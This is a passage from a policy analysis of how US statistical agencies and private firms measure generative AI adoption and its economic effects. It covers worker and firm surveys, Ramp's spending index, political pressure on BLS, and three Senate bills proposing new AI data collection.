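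Depth of use is a more serious problem for the premise. According to the tracker, American workers spent 5.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI in August 2026, and it saved them 2.1 percent of their hours. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow" because in most of the occupations and tasks where people use it, fewer than half of the workers do.

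The share of workers using generative AI has also stopped rising, at least for now. It was 40.7 percent in November 2025 and 40.5 percent in August 2026. Over roughly the same months, the share of firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from about 17 to 24 percent. Firms may be formally adopting AI that their staff were already using, but neither survey can show that.

Whether AI also improves faster depends on how improvement is measured. Zhu's price index for AI services fell by about 40 percent a year, with a wide margin of error, and BEA's index for personal computers fell by 33 percent a year in the late 1990s. By this measure, AI is improving about as fast as personal computers did then. At the pace METR reports, the length of software tasks that models can complete would have grown elevenfold between the Census Bureau's two AI supplements, but nobody has a comparable figure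 for computers.

### Who needs the figures sooner?

AI's measured effects on the whole economy are small so far, which is a reason for patience. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in a separate paper on Europe and the US, find no clear evidence that employment changed with an industry's use of AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews the dispute over what to expect next. Today's figures fit a slow technology and the early stage of a fast one equally well. Electricity took decades to raise measured productivity, and if AI is as slow, annual statistics will be frequent enough.

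Supporters of faster monitoring reply that nobody can collect a baseline afterward. Suppose economists notice in 2029 that accounting firms have hired fewer graduates since 2027. To find out whether AI was the reason, they would compare firms that had adopted it by 2026 with firms that had not. If no agency had asked firms about adoption in 2026, the economists would have to rely on managers' memories, and some of the firms would have closed. This argument supports collecting data early, but an agency could still take its time checking and publishing the data.

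The Annual Business Survey shows how long the usual process takes, even for a survey that the Census Bureau already runs. The U.S. Census Bureau (2026) opened a 60-day comment period on the latest edition on September 2, 2025, and a 30-day one in February 2026. Collection was to start in May 2026, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes federal notices. The questions are about 2025. The Bureau published its finding about 2022 in September 2025, so if this edition takes as long, its findings will appear in the autumn of 2028.

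Congress has said that it wants more monitoring. A statement attached to the 2026 spending law encourages BLS to evaluate AI's effects, "including job loss, creation, and displacement", as quoted in a letter from several senators (Senator Warner's office, 2026). Roll Call reports that at a Senate hearing in July, Senator Jim Banks complained that existing statistics often fail to show how the tasks within an occupation are changing. But few current decisions would change with a figure published every two weeks. The need for speed is better established for collecting data than for publishing it.

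### What private data can and cannot do

Ramp, the corporate card company, has a good case against relying on official figures. It had called the Census Bureau's rate of AI use too low before the 2025 rewording of the Bureau's question nearly doubled it. Ramp's data also show which AI companies businesses pay, which the Bureau's regular question does not cover. In December 2025, 36.8 percent of the businesses in Ramp's data paid OpenAI, 16.7 percent paid Anthropic and 4.3 percent paid Google. Ramp's index now appears beside the official series in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database.

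Ramp says its own count probably misses some businesses, though, namely those that get Google's Gemini at no extra cost with their office software. The more basic difference is that an AI company's records contain only its own users, whereas measuring the share of all firms that use AI requires a sample drawn from all firms, including those that have never paid for AI.

Usage records have a second weakness. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* compares a survey of workers with studies of chat logs and finds that the log studies tend to classify conversations as generic activities that many occupations share. If a lawyer asks a chatbot to shorten a clause, a log may show only that someone edited text. A survey can ask the person's occupation and which part of the job the chatbot helped with.

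| | BTOS | Ramp's index | AI companies' usage reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A sample of nearly all employers, of which about one in ten replies | Ramp's customers | One company's users |
| What outsiders can check | Questions, method and sampling error | The published rate, but not the payments behind it | Published tables, but not the conversations |
| Continuity | Two changes of wording within a year | No wording to change, but customers come and go | The company decides what to publish, and when |
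| Interest in the result | Sells no AI, but takes orders from the president | Promotes its index as a better guide than the Bureau's | Gains if AI looks useful and popular |

Surveys by universities and central banks fall between official and private data, because the institutions running them have no product to sell but are not obliged to keep them going. The Atlanta Fed's panel had asked its AI questions only once when Allen compared the surveys. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* finds that survey results differ even on whether the use of generative AI for work is rising, with one team reporting a fall and two others reporting continued increases.

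The main advantages of official figures over private data are their sample and their published method. The BTOS's low response rate weakens the advantage of the sample, and rewording a question without linking the old and new results loses much of the continuity that a government series should have. Private data are better for spotting an error in the official figure, as Ramp did, than for replacing it.

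### What limits the agencies

Faster monitoring needs staff, survey responses and some protection from political pressure, and US agencies are short of all three. Only about one in ten firms responds to the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS).

*Interference With and Weakening of Statistical Agencies Threaten Nation's Data*, published by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities in November 2026, reports that the Trump administration cut more than 264,000 federal positions in its first 18 months, with large cuts at the agencies that produce statistics. The center opposes the administration's cuts to social programs and argues that weaker statistics could hide the harm those cuts do. It also sees signs of an effort to politicize the data.

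The administration describes its aims differently. *Inside Commerce efforts to break data siloes and improve integrity* (Robles, 2026) covers the Commerce Department's plans to connect data that its agencies hold separately. The department's Census Bureau has also proposed ending questions about race in the census it runs every ten years and changing who counts as living in the country. The bureau says these changes would be faithful to the Constitution, protect the core data better, and improve efficiency.

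The sharpest conflict was over revisions. On August 1, 2025, President Trump dismissed the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, hours after a weak jobs report that also lowered the estimates for the two previous months. He claimed, without evidence, that BLS had rigged the figures, and the White House pointed to the agency's record of large revisions. BLS revises its monthly estimates largely because some employers reply late. Publishing sooner therefore means revising more, and an agency whose head can be fired over a revision has a reason to publish later. That incentive threatens timely figures on AI at least as much as a lack of money does.

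Shutdowns cause a different kind of delay. The 2025 shutdown left BTOS without three rounds of data, and BEA had to postpone an estimate of third-quarter GDP and its October income figures. Delays also spread from one agency to another, because BEA builds GDP from Census Bureau surveys and from BLS data on prices, wages and employment (American Economic Association, 2026).

Clearance looks like the easiest constraint to fix. The second AI supplement spent more than five months in clearance, although nobody commented on the first notice, while the wording that followed the executive order on "Super Intelligence" reached firms in 20 days. Clearance can evidently be fast when the White House wants it to be. Agencies could use the quiet months to test and clear questions they expect to need, so that they don't have to choose between retesting their wording and meeting their date, as BLS did in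 2016.

### Proposals and what they would cost

Most of the concrete proposals are in three Senate bills, all with sponsors from both parties. The broadest is the *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, which Banks introduced in December 2025. Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd introduced the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* in April, and Senators Mark Kelly, Banks and Todd Young introduced the *AI DATA Act* in June.

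| Proposal | Who makes it | Past case that supports it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing AI questions | Kelly, Banks and Young | Online retail sales, comparable since 1999 | No sum named |
| Split samples when wording changes | None of the three bills | The 2025 rewording in BTOS | Wider margins of error for a few weeks |
| A shared definition of AI use | Carol Rogers, a state data expert | The OECD's single definition of an online order | A series break wherever a survey changes |
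| Business data shared between agencies | Census Bureau | The 1998 gap in software spending | Staff time and tighter security |
| AI providers' usage records | Warner and Budd; Banks | Tax forms for platform work | $7 million over five years in the PREPARE Act |
| Capability tests outside the statistical agencies | Banks, in part | Schoolchildren's reading scores since the 1970s | $7 million over five years |

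Under the AI DATA Act, the Census Bureau would have to ask about AI in BTOS and publish the results every quarter for ten years. The Bureau already publishes every two weeks, so the bill would add little speed. It would make the questions more secure than the gig work supplement, whose funding lapsed for more than a decade. The more ambitious part of the bill is a monthly BLS survey of hiring and separations by occupation. It would show whether an insurer had stopped hiring clerks or salespeople, but employers would have to sort every hire by job, which would probably account for most of the cost.

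The PREPARE Act would add AI questions to five surveys within a year, including the Current Population Survey and the American Time Use Survey, which could record hours spent with AI. But the act bars new money for the questions, so staff would have to take time from other work, and they would face the same conditions in which BLS skipped its second round of tests. In a statement published by Senator Mark Kelly's office, McEntarfer supported the AI DATA Act and said the country spends "virtually nothing on measuring [AI's] impact on workers and the economy".

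Adding a question costs little compared with running a new survey. The Bureau's mandatory Annual Integrated Economic Survey takes 305,340 businesses a total of 687,015 hours, according to PolicyRisk's *Census Bureau Refreshes Business Money Quiz for 2026 Efficiency* (2026). That is about five times as many hours as BTOS takes, and the businesses' time is worth more than $28 million at the accountant's wage that the Bureau uses for BTOS.

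Adding a question to an existing survey also makes it possible to compare a new technology with an older one. Since 2002, Eurostat's household survey has asked about internet use in the past three months. In 2025 it added generative AI, with the same three-month period and education groups. *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026) used these data to compare the two technologies in 16 countries at similar levels of use, rather than at similar times since launch. In the EU in 2025, 49.0 percent of people with higher education used generative AI, compared with 22.3 percent of those with the least education.

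Of the options in the table, split samples would burden firms least, because no firm would answer an extra question. Publishing two rates for the same two weeks, say 11 and 17 percent, would also be easier to interpret than what the public saw in 2025, which was 10 percent and then 17.3 percent eight weeks later. An agency might still worry that publishing two rates together would make people doubt both.

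Rogers (2026), who directs the Indiana Business Research Center, supports the PREPARE Act and urged senators at the July hearing to set standards for definitions "so that we compare apples to apples". The bill would require the two departments that run the surveys to consult each other on what AI covers, but either could still narrow the term, for example to language models. In the Atlanta Fed's survey, narrowing it that way lowered the figure from 78 percent to 54 percent. If the two departments narrowed the term differently, their figures would be hard to compare. It would be safer to ask about language models and other AI in separate questions, as the Census Bureau did with wholesalers' EDI sales, and let users combine the answers.

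Since October 2, 2026, the Census Bureau has been able to share some company-level survey answers with BEA. The Census Project's *FRN on Census Bureau Data Sharing with BEA* (2026) quotes the Federal Register notice, which says BEA will use the answers to understand anomalies and may compare a company's answers across both agencies' surveys. Such sharing would have helped with the 1998 software figures, for which analysts had to reconstruct why businesses reported much less spending than BEA estimated from sellers' receipts.

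The notice covers only voluntary surveys, so it leaves out the mandatory annual survey, which was due to start collecting new detail on software spending in 2026. Sharing could also reduce response rates further, because firms answer partly on the Bureau's promise of confidentiality and the arrangement might make some of them wary. At the July hearing, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, proposed linking firms' survey answers to their actual hiring and wages, which would be more useful.

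Companies could also send data straight from their own systems. The Census Project's *Federal Register Notice on Direct Digital Data Feeds* (2025) describes a voluntary Census Bureau program that would start with large companies, which would save the most time. If a feed included payments to AI suppliers, nobody would have to decide whether the firm "uses AI", because its records would already show it, as they do for online sales. But a program that starts with large companies will miss most firms for years.

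Access to AI providers' own records is the most contested idea, and both bills that address it make participation voluntary. Under the Workforce Transparency Act, providers could submit totals by type of task, state and age group. The data would have to be at least 91 days old, so they would be less current than BTOS data. Providers could not submit data protected by their contracts with business customers, so much workplace use of AI might be missing. Federal agencies could not treat a company worse for not taking part.

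The bill also forbids publishing anything that could be traced to one provider, which could distort the series. Suppose one provider reports 600 million conversations a month, and a second, with 300 million, joins a year later. The published total rises by half even though nobody is using AI more, and users of the data cannot subtract the second provider's figures. The PREPARE Act handles this a little better because it provides for a public list of participants who agree to be named. It would also limit the data to statistical purposes and rule out their use in antitrust cases, which might persuade more companies to join. Tax forms worked for measuring platform work because companies had to file them.

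To measure capability, the PREPARE Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement laboratory, run prize competitions for tests of how well AI can do the tasks in particular jobs. The organizers would have to look for tests that are unlikely to leak into training data or quickly become too easy. Keeping this work out of BLS and the Census Bureau makes sense, because testing models takes access and skills that survey agencies lack, and the institutes that already do it focus on security. But the funding, $7 million over five years, may not be enough. That is $1.4 million a year, less than the government spends on BTOS. It would pay for writing some tests, and the bill allows grants to maintain them. Running them on every major model every year, with professionals grading the results, would cost much more.
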